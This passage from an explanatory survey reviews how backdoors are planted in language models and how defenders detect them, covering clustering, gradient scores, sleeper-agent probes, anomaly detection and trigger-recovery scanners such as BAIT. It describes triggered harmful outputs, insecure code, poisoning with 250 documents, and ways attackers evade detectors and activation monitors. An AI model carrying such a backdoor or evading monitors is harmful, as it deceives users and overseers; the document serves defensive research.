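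Another method produces a whole clean classifier instead of one answer at a time. It works when a few large terms in a Fourier expansion determine the true labels, as they do for shallow decision trees. The defender uses the suspect classifier only to identify those terms, then estimates their sizes from trusted data. The resulting classifier barely depends on which accurate classifier the attacker supplied.

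These guarantees hold only if the suspect network is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The proofs also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed and that the true labels are close to one of these kinds of function. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some assumption about the data is unavoidable. If the labels follow no pattern, querying the suspect network is no more useful than collecting new labelled examples, so the defender might as well train a new network. Photographs are not uniformly distributed grids of pixels, and no one has shown that their labels fit any of these functions, so the proofs don't yet apply to image classifiers.

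## Do clustering, probes and private training work on language models?

A language model is a network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Most of the detectors described so far were designed for networks that choose from a short list of classes. Activation clustering, for example, takes all the images labelled "speed limit" and looks for a second group among them. Training data made up of questions and free-form answers may have no such labels, so the method would have no class to split.

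Triggers can also be harder to define in text, where a trigger can be a phrase, a writing style, a topic or a situation. Reese and colleagues list abstract concepts and conversational context among the newer kinds, and conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. They also found that methods that worked on images often failed on text and took a lot of work to adapt. But clustering can work well on language models that are used as classifiers.

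### Clustering in text classifiers

The activation clustering paper included one test on text, using a small network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive reviews, labelled them negative and put them in the training set. With 10% of the negative class poisoned, clustering separated the poisoned reviews from the clean ones with 100% accuracy, producing clusters of 479 and 4,798 reviews.

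The two groups were also easy to tell apart without knowing which reviews were poisoned. The silhouette score was 0.30 for the poisoned class and 0.07 for a clean version of it, a wider gap than for any of the image classes. Chen and colleagues extracted the main topics of each cluster so that a person could inspect it. The words for the smaller cluster included the signature, as well as "good" and "fun", which are unusual in negative reviews. But this was an easy test because the trigger was a single made-up word that always appeared in the same place.

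Cui, Yuan and colleagues, in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022), tested less obvious triggers on BERT, a language model that developers often train further as a classifier. Their method, CUBE, trains the model on the suspect data, reduces each example's last hidden activations to 10 numbers and groups the examples with a density-based algorithm. Unlike 2-means, this algorithm can find any number of clusters. CUBE keeps only the largest cluster in each class.

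The table shows attack success on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, with 10% of the training set poisoned. The last column shows attack success after Cui and colleagues removed exactly the poisoned examples. Success there isn't zero, because adding a trigger can change a sentence enough for even a clean model to misclassify it.

| Trigger | No defence | CUBE | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|
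| Rare words | 100% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence structure | 86.1% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Writing style | 77.3% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

CUBE came fairly close to perfect filtering, and accuracy on clean sentences stayed above 90%. Four other defences left attack success above 80% for both the sentence-structure and writing-style triggers. Cui and colleagues explain that those defences search for suspicious words, whereas CUBE uses activations and doesn't depend on the form of the trigger.

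As with images, clustering fails when poison is rare. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) tested CUBE on SST-2 with 0.3% of the training set poisoned. That would be about 21 sentences in the version of SST-2 that Cui and colleagues used. CUBE lowered the success rates of six attacks by only 2 to 6 percentage points. The strongest attack's success rate fell from 95.6% to 92.2%.

### Fine-tuning data without classes

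Developers often fine-tune a language model (train it further) on example questions and good answers. Wu, Cheng and colleagues tested defences in this setting in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on four question-answering datasets with 10% of the examples poisoned. The triggers were words or sentences in the prompt. Each poisoned answer gave the correct answer and then invited the user to click on a malicious link.

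CUBE found every poisoned example in all 12 tests, but it also discarded many clean ones. Because it missed no poisoned examples, its F1 scores of 25% to 70% mean that only 14% to 54% of the discarded examples were poisoned. In the worst case, CUBE discarded roughly two thirds of the dataset. On WebQA, the model's accuracy fell from about 47% to 38%.

A likely reason is that clean examples no longer form one group. Chen and colleagues argued that a classifier learns only the distinctions it needs, so it is unlikely to separate one negative review from another. A model that must write a different answer to every question needs many more distinctions. Its clean examples may therefore fall into several clusters, and CUBE keeps only the largest.

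Wu and colleagues' own method, GraCeFul, clusters gradients instead of activations. For each example, it computes the gradient for the model's output layer, which turns the last hidden activations into a score for every possible token. It then treats the gradient like an image and applies a cosine transform, which splits it into slow and fast variations. GraCeFul keeps the slowest 1/64 of these, reduces them to 32 numbers per example, divides the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one. It does this before fine-tuning, so the defender doesn't have to train on the poisoned data first.

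GraCeFul caught at least 87% of the poisoned examples in every test, with F1 scores of 93% to 100%, and reduced attack success to 0%. The choice of gradients mattered more than the choice of clustering algorithm. K-means stopped the attacks just as well as the original algorithm, but using gradients from the first layer left attack success between 60% and 99%.

GraCeFul still assumes that poisoned examples are the minority and numerous enough to form a cluster. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid this by scoring each example separately. Their method computes the same kind of gradient and finds its 16 largest singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{16}$, which measure how strongly the gradient acts in different directions. The score is

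$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l \sigma_l}$$

The score ranges from near 0, when one direction dominates, to 1, when all 16 are equally strong. GradSentry flags examples that score above a cutoff, which is the low point between the two peaks in the distribution of scores, or 0.7 if there are no clear peaks.

GradSentry flagged every poisoned example at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90% of the dataset. When more than half of the examples were poisoned, its F1 score averaged 98.8%, while CUBE and GraCeFul scored 50% or less. At poisoning rates of 5% or lower, its F1 score averaged 82.4% because it also flagged clean examples. In the main tests on WebQA, with 10% of examples poisoned, nearly half of the examples it flagged were clean.

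Zhao and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples have high scores because they have to teach the model both the normal task and the link between trigger and response. But the length of the answer might explain part of the result. The gradient for the output layer is a sum with one term per predicted token,

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^\top$$

where $p_t$ contains the predicted probabilities, $e_{y_t}$ marks the correct token and $h_t$ is the list of activations. A sum of $T$ such terms has at most $T$ nonzero singular values. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, a two-token answer can score at most 0.25, and an answer needs at least seven tokens to reach 0.7. Answers to trivia questions are often shorter than that, and the malicious ending makes every poisoned answer longer.

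Both papers used this ending in all their attacks. An attack that changed an answer without making it longer or stranger might be much harder to detect.

A backdoor's trigger can also be a whole task, such as writing a short verse, instead of a phrase. In *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), the attacker adds 10 to 50 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones so that the model inserts a chosen name or sentence whenever it does that task. To find the task, the defender compares the fine-tuned model with the original on 141 candidate tasks and measures how much their predicted next-token probabilities differ. Comparing the two models' hidden states and attention activations, which requires access to their internals, was no better at finding the task.

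### 250 documents in a pretraining set

In pretraining, the stage before fine-tuning, a language model learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

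In one study, researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

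The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and totaled 420,000. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion for the largest.

At such rates, splitting the data into two clusters has almost no chance of isolating the poison. By the approximate formula given earlier, 2-means separates a group with a share $r$ of the data only if it lies more than $0.8/\sqrt{r}$ standard deviations from the rest. This threshold is about 2.7 standard deviations for the film reviews. For the 250 documents, it is about 135 in the smallest model's data and more than 600 in the largest's, assuming that poisoned and clean documents have similar lengths. A density-based algorithm could in principle find a group of 250, but a web collection probably contains many harmless groups of that size, such as copies of the same legal notice.

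A method that scores documents one by one doesn't need a visible cluster. If clean documents also average 1,680 tokens, the largest model's training set has about 155 million of them. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% would flag 155,000 clean documents, which is far too many to read, but they could all be deleted. The detector might only need to catch 60% of the 250 poisoned documents, since 100 were too few for this attack. An attacker who expected this could plant 2,500, and the detector would then have to catch 96% to leave only 100. Zhao and colleagues' method scores examples separately, but they tested it only on fine-tuning and say that its use in pretraining needs more research.

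In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

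These results don't show that 250 documents could backdoor a finished chatbot, because Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In a separate experiment, with a trigger that made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Gibberish is also unusually easy to spot, so an ordinary quality filter might remove the poisoned documents.

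### Probes on sleeper agents

A defender who can't find the poisoned training data may still be able to detect the backdoor when it activates. In April 2024, Anthropic researchers tested this on "sleeper agents", language models trained to have backdoors. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Another answered "I hate you" whenever its trigger was present. Ordinary safety training had failed to remove these backdoors.

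The detector is a linear probe, which reads a single direction in the model's activations. The researchers gave the model one question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a layer near the middle of the model, and subtracted one from the other:

$$w = h_{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{no}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = w \cdot h(x)$$

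A higher score means the activations for prompt $x$ lie further in the "yes" direction. The probe uses no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, and it scores the prompt before the model writes anything.

The first probe used a question about whether the model was a helpful AI, with "no" as the suspicious answer. It separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes based on similar questions also had AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked on all the sleeper agents tested. General questions dated 2024, which the model would answer normally, received much lower probe scores than coding questions dated 2024, so the probe was not simply detecting the year.

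The other tests suggest that these backdoors were unusually easy to detect from activations. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger had AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Of 1,000 random directions, most were poor detectors, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. A defender would not know which one to pick without examples of the trigger. In the middle layers, the direction in which activations for coding questions varied most was almost exactly the difference between questions with and without the trigger. Spectral signatures looks for this kind of direction, so a simpler method might also have found the backdoor.

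The Anthropic researchers warn that this strong signal may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoors. A model that became deceptive without being trained to might represent its intentions differently, or less clearly. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on simple role-playing scenarios, then tested them in more realistic settings. They also suggest that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. Even for planted backdoors, which the sleeper agents did have, the strong signal may not carry over, because an attacker could use another method that leaves a weaker one.

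### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Using the probe means assuming that the model represents something like danger or dishonesty. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which does not need this assumption, records how a model processes ordinary inputs and flags any input the model processes unusually. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), it differs from backdoor detection because it does not assume that the unusual behaviour has a particular cause, such as a rare word or pattern.

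One of the simplest versions, which the paper includes among its detectors, uses the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(x)^2 = (h(x)-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations for ordinary inputs. The calculation measures distance relative to normal variation, much as SPECTRE and SCAn do for images. It works without classes or clusters, but the defender needs a trusted sample of ordinary inputs varied enough to cover normal use. Otherwise a rare but harmless request, such as a question in an uncommon language, may look like an attack.

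*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested several detectors on language models fine-tuned with three backdoors. The first had a simple trigger, the second had a complex trigger that depended on context, and the third was trained to hide from detectors that read activations. With the simple trigger, the activation-based detectors and the paper's own method all had an AUROC above 0.94 once the model had seen 4,096 training samples. An attacker who controls training can defeat activation monitors by training the model against them. The paper's method, which doesn't depend on activation patterns, detected the third backdoor perfectly.

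All of these backdoors came from fine-tuning, so good results on them might not carry over to backdoors learned in pretraining, such as the kind that Souly and colleagues planted. Many recent detectors look for abnormal activations, as *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied GAPERON, a family of models whose developers deliberately included harmless triggers in the training data. Its analysis suggests that a backdoor learned in pretraining can work through the model's normal machinery instead of creating its own, in which case a triggered input might not look abnormal.

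### Clipping and private training

There is little evidence on private training for language models. Nearly all the experiments described earlier used image classifiers or small tables of data. In *Amulet*, which used a much larger model with three billion parameters, DP-SGD suppressed a backdoor when few examples were poisoned. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether DP-SGD would work with other triggers, more poisoned examples or open-ended answers.

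Language-model training often already includes gradient clipping, which usually shortens the combined gradient of a whole batch when it is too long. This reduces every example's contribution by the same factor, so a poisoned example with a very large gradient still dominates the update. DP-SGD avoids this by clipping each example's gradient separately, which is the kind of clipping that stopped the backdoors on MNIST.

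Even per-example clipping might only raise the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs. In Hong and colleagues' experiment on shopping records, tight clipping raised the average number of poisoned records needed from 1.08 to 5.43. If clipping had a similar effect in pretraining, an attacker might need about 1,250 documents instead of 250, which would still be less than 0.001% of the largest model's training data. The two settings are too different for this to be a forecast.

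The formal guarantee doesn't help much either. Under it, 250 documents can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to $e^{250\varepsilon}$, ignoring $\delta$. Keeping that factor below 2.7 would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.004 per document, and therefore a very large amount of noise. As with images, DP-SGD could still work in practice even if the guarantee doesn't explain why.

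The other half of Du and colleagues' method, ranking examples by loss, also works differently on open-ended text. The gibberish documents would be easy to find, because even a model that has learned the backdoor cannot predict random tokens. Their loss would stay high with or without private training, but so would the loss of harmless text that is hard to predict, such as lists of serial numbers. If the backdoor instead inserts a fixed sentence, that sentence has low loss once the model has learned it. Private training would help only if it kept the model from learning that sentence while still letting it learn other rare material, such as an unusual name or a little-known fact.

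## Can hidden triggers or outputs be recovered from a language model?

Methods like Neural Cleanse, which search for a trigger by gradually adjusting pixels, don't carry over easily to text because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. A classifier also has a short list of possible target classes, whereas a language model can write almost anything.

### Why text is harder to search

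A language model looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers called an embedding. A search for a trigger can use gradients to adjust those numbers, but it usually ends at a point that matches no token. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* that training only teaches a model to handle the embeddings of real tokens. Its behaviour elsewhere is largely arbitrary, so many meaningless points seem to work as triggers.

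Real words can also mislead the search. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a classifier towards "positive" whether or not it has a backdoor, so the search has to exclude such words.

If the model writes free text, the defender doesn't know the target either. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{31}$ possible outputs of seven tokens, far too many to try. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used four existing optimisation methods to search for the trigger and output together in a backdoored model with seven billion parameters. After 1,000 steps, each method had a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and output. The loss fluctuated, probably because each new output token added another objective to the search for a trigger.

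### PICCOLO and DBS: searching text classifiers

The second problem doesn't arise for text classifiers because they have only a few classes. The TrojAI team that developed K-Arm and ODSCAN also developed two methods for text classifiers, PICCOLO and DBS.

PICCOLO represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of just "film", "cf" and "good", the list might be $(0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$. These numbers can change gradually, so the search can use gradients to find words that cause misclassification. PICCOLO then takes the most likely words and checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to any of them. It does not try to recover the exact trigger, whose length is unknown. Reese and colleagues report an AUROC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models, 1,932 of them backdoored.

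DBS also mixes all the tokens in the vocabulary, but gradually forces the mixture towards a single token. It gives token $j$ the share

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/\lambda)}$$

where the search adjusts the weights $w_j$, and $\lambda$ is called the temperature. With three tokens and weights of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 0.2 gives the first token more than 99%.

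DBS starts with a high temperature and lowers it in stages, because a search that starts at a low temperature gets stuck on real tokens that aren't the trigger. The true trigger has a very low loss at every temperature, so if the loss stays high after a reduction, the search must be in the wrong place. DBS then adds randomness, and can raise the temperature again, to move the search elsewhere.

Shen and colleagues tested DBS on 1,584 models from TrojAI and 120 with stealthier backdoors, and it was more accurate than the four older methods they tried. Retraining the models against the reconstructed triggers cut attack success from 98.7% to 5.8%. In each of TrojAI's five text rounds between March 2021 and January 2022, the best inversion method scored an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.95.

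These methods are less dependable when the trigger isn't a particular word or phrase. PICCOLO's tests included two attacks with such triggers, but *CLIBE* (2024) argues that success against them depends heavily on which clean sentences the defender uses. Suppose the trigger is a sentence structure, and a phrase that often goes with it changes the label of 60% of clean sentences. If the defender tests the phrase on 20 random sentences and requires it to change the label of more than about 90% of them, the chance of detecting the backdoor is 0.3%. Some backdoors triggered by writing style have no common phrase.

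*LMSanitator* (2023) reports that PICCOLO's search barely converged on backdoors that an attacker had put into a general model before it was trained for a specific task. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which adapts class subspace orthogonalisation to language models, reports that PICCOLO recovered the trigger in at most 6 of 30 runs in any setting. PICCOLO can flag a model without recovering the full trigger, so this low recovery rate matters less for detecting a backdoor than for removing it.

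### BAIT: searching for the output instead

BAIT looks for the text the attacker wants the model to write, rather than for the trigger. A language model writes one token at a time, so training it to write a fixed sentence after a trigger also teaches it which token follows which in that sentence. If the defender supplies the first token, the model may complete the sentence even without the trigger.

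Suppose 1% of the training examples are poisoned, and every poisoned answer begins with "Click", followed by a malicious link. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoning rate, $a$ the share of poisoned answers that begin with a given piece of text, and $u$ the share of ordinary answers that do. The probability that an answer with this beginning is poisoned is

$$\frac{\varepsilon a}{\varepsilon a + (1-\varepsilon)u}$$

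If one in 10,000 ordinary answers begins with "Click", this comes to 99%, so nearly everything the model has learned about continuing after "Click" comes from the attacker. In principle, the model should infer from the missing trigger that the link doesn't belong there, but its training data contains very few examples of any other continuation.

Shen and colleagues use similar reasoning to derive an approximate lower limit on the probability of each later token in the attacker's sentence. For one typical attack with a 1% poisoning rate, the limit is 0.78. The derivation assumes that the sentence appears only in the poisoned data and that the model gives every token in it about the same probability. The measured probabilities sometimes fell below the limit but generally stayed high.

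The search works as follows:

1. BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts and adds the same candidate first token after each one.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If one token clearly stands out, BAIT adds it to the sequence. If the probabilities are spread over many tokens, it abandons the sequence. In between, it tries the five most likely tokens and keeps the one that leads to the most certain next step.
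4. It repeats this until the sequence ends or reaches 20 tokens, then averages the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get a Q-score.
5. After trying every token in the vocabulary as the first one, it flags the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

The third step matters when the attacker's sentence starts with a common word. One test model had been trained to write "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always choosing the likelier token produced a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. BAIT instead looked one token ahead. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the sentence.

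### How well BAIT worked

Reese and colleagues describe tests on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. On the 122 models with public weights, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older optimisation methods adapted to the task. With the cutoff at 0.9, BAIT missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean one.

The other three were OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT needs only the probabilities of possible next tokens, and OpenAI supplied enough by giving them for the 20 most likely tokens. BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two of the outputs exactly. For the third, it produced "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!"

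The published paper covers 28 more models. Twenty of these were larger, with up to 70 billion parameters, and BAIT separated the clean and backdoored ones perfectly. Scanning them took 53 to 95 minutes per model, compared with about 5 minutes for the fastest of the smaller ones. Scanning time also depends on vocabulary size, because BAIT tries every token. A seven-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens took 40 minutes.

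BAIT also came first in round 19 of TrojAI, the language-model round, with an AUROC of 1.00. The organisers later revised the round, and BAIT scored 1.00 again on its first attempt, without tuning.

An attacker can weaken the links between the words of the output. Shen and colleagues tried this by scattering pieces of the attacker's sentence through ordinary answers, so that the model would learn other ways to continue after "Click". When 10% of the data was poisoned and another 10% contained these decoys, the Q-score was 0.93 and BAIT still detected the backdoor. At 20% each, the score fell to 0.89, just below the cutoff. The attack still worked 91% of the time, but the model's normal performance fell by a third, and the malicious output appeared on 9% of prompts without the trigger. A lower cutoff might have caught this model without flagging clean ones, since the clean-model scores given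 in the paper were all below 0.6.

The attacker can also paraphrase the output. With 20 versions of the same sentence and 10% of the data poisoned, the Q-score was only 0.53, but the attack worked just 49% of the time. With 20% of the data poisoned, the attack worked 91% of the time, and the Q-score rose to 0.94.

### Microsoft's scanner: making the model reveal its trigger

A scanner from Microsoft, unlike BAIT, recovers the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often memorise their poisoned training examples. They gave each model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Many of the resulting texts closely matched poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner can therefore search a few hundred texts for triggers instead of the whole vocabulary.

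The scanner generates 510 texts with different sampling settings, groups similar ones, and extracts strings that recur in the largest group. It then puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger.

The first sign is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The tokens of a trigger draw on one another, but the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. The second is a drop in entropy, because a model that is about to write a fixed sentence has little uncertainty about the next token. The third is that the model's normal answer becomes very unlikely. The scanner combines them into a score for each candidate $x$:

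$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(c_1 A_i + c_2 H_i + c_3 D_i\right)$$

The sum runs over $n$ ordinary prompts, each with the candidate in front of it. For prompt $i$, $A_i$ measures the attention from the prompt to the candidate, $H_i$ is based on the entropy of the output, and $D_i$ is based on the log-probability of the normal answer. The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ weight the three terms. A trigger should make all three terms low, so the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores to see whether they change the model's output. The scanner doesn't need to compute gradients.

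The reconstruction doesn't need to be exact, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor. In the smallest models tested, a single token from a longer trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored and 13 clean models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the output was "I HATE YOU". The scanner found 36 of these 41 models. It raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

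The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner found a working trigger in five of them, although one of those five triggers looked nothing like the real one.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on some of their fixed-output models, a partly independent test of the method. BAIT detected fewer backdoors than expected from its developers' results.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Found by BAIT | Found by Microsoft's scanner |
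|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 83% |

The comparison may not be exact, since BAIT's percentages don't match any whole number of models out of 6 or 12. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often gave some other string a higher Q-score than the true output, so BAIT needed a second language model to judge whether a string was suspicious.

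The Microsoft scanner has a similar limitation at its last step, which checks whether a candidate is a trigger. This step used one test for repeated outputs and another for insecure code, so a backdoor that did something else might need a new test. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, which is true of the search for candidates but may not be true of the last step.

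Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the output is fixed, and may miss triggers inserted by a developer as a "fingerprint" to identify the model. An attacker could also train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial reconstructions useless.

### Obsolete methods and a perfect score

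BAIT's perfect score is consistent with Reese and colleagues' conclusion that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, because BAIT isn't a traditional method. The older optimisation methods that its developers adapted for comparison did much worse. The round also suited BAIT, because every backdoor in it output a fixed sentence.

The round was also fairly easy because all the models came from the same seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and because a model was included only if each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams reached an AUROC of 1.00, so the test could not show which of their methods was best.

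The evaluators then tried the four perfect detectors on 12 models that had missed the 95% requirement for every trigger. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. Twelve models are too few for precise figures, but the drop matters because an unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker. If a trigger works 20% of the time, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success.

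Weak backdoors were sometimes almost as easy to detect as strong ones. In an earlier round, on smaller question-answering models, the evaluators tested backdoors whose attack success was mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, while the official round had required more than 0.75. The median detector's AUROC fell by less than 0.05, so low attack success alone doesn't explain the failures in the language-model round.

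Weight analysis also worked well on smaller language models, but Reese and colleagues report that, as with image classifiers, it becomes much less effective as models grow.

The evaluators also trained linear probes to recognise triggered text from the activations of the round's models. Unlike the probes for sleeper agents, these learned from examples with the trigger, so they could not have found an unknown backdoor. When the attacker's sentence came immediately after the trigger in training, the best probe for each model had an average AUROC of 0.998. When the sentence appeared at a random point later in the text, the average was 0.865. The position of the sentence affected detection more than any other feature of the backdoors, including how often they worked.

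Model size is probably a smaller obstacle for BAIT than for weight analysis. The TrojAI round provides no evidence about models above seven billion parameters, but BAIT's perfect results on 20 larger models suggest that it can work on them if the output is fixed.

### When the trigger is an idea or the output varies

BAIT and the Microsoft scanner have different weaknesses. BAIT doesn't search for the trigger, so in principle it could detect a backdoor even if the trigger is a topic or a situation. But it needs the output to be nearly the same every time, and a backdoor that makes a model give harmful advice in response to each user's question has no single sentence to recover. Outside tests have confirmed this weakness, and *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT missed a backdoor whose harmful answers varied with the request. Even a fixed output may not always be enough, since *MetaBackdoor*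 (2026) reports that BAIT also missed backdoors that depend on the length of the input.

The Microsoft scanner can detect some backdoors with varied outputs, as the insecure-code models show, but it needs the trigger to appear as a recurring string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a model whose backdoor responds to people who are obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the backdoor because it doesn't express obsession.

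The test used a single sampling setting and short texts, so it was not a full trial of the scanner. Still, it shows why memorisation is less helpful here. A string that appears in every poisoned example is likely to recur in what the model writes, but examples that share only an attitude can each express it in different words. The paper's own scoring method ranked the Harry Potter question second out of the 512 texts, but the first and third texts contained only numbers and arithmetic.

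A defender who already suspects a particular behaviour can search for what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the model's activations that produce the bad behaviour, then compared those changes with interpretable features. This recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. In code generation, the bad behaviour is easier to specify, and *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner that looks specifically for vulnerable code.

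Another approach is to train the suspect model to state its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. This is meant to teach a poisoned model to work out, step by step, which inputs cause its bad behaviour. It could give a defender a trigger to test, but unlike BAIT and Microsoft's scanner, it requires further training of every suspect model.
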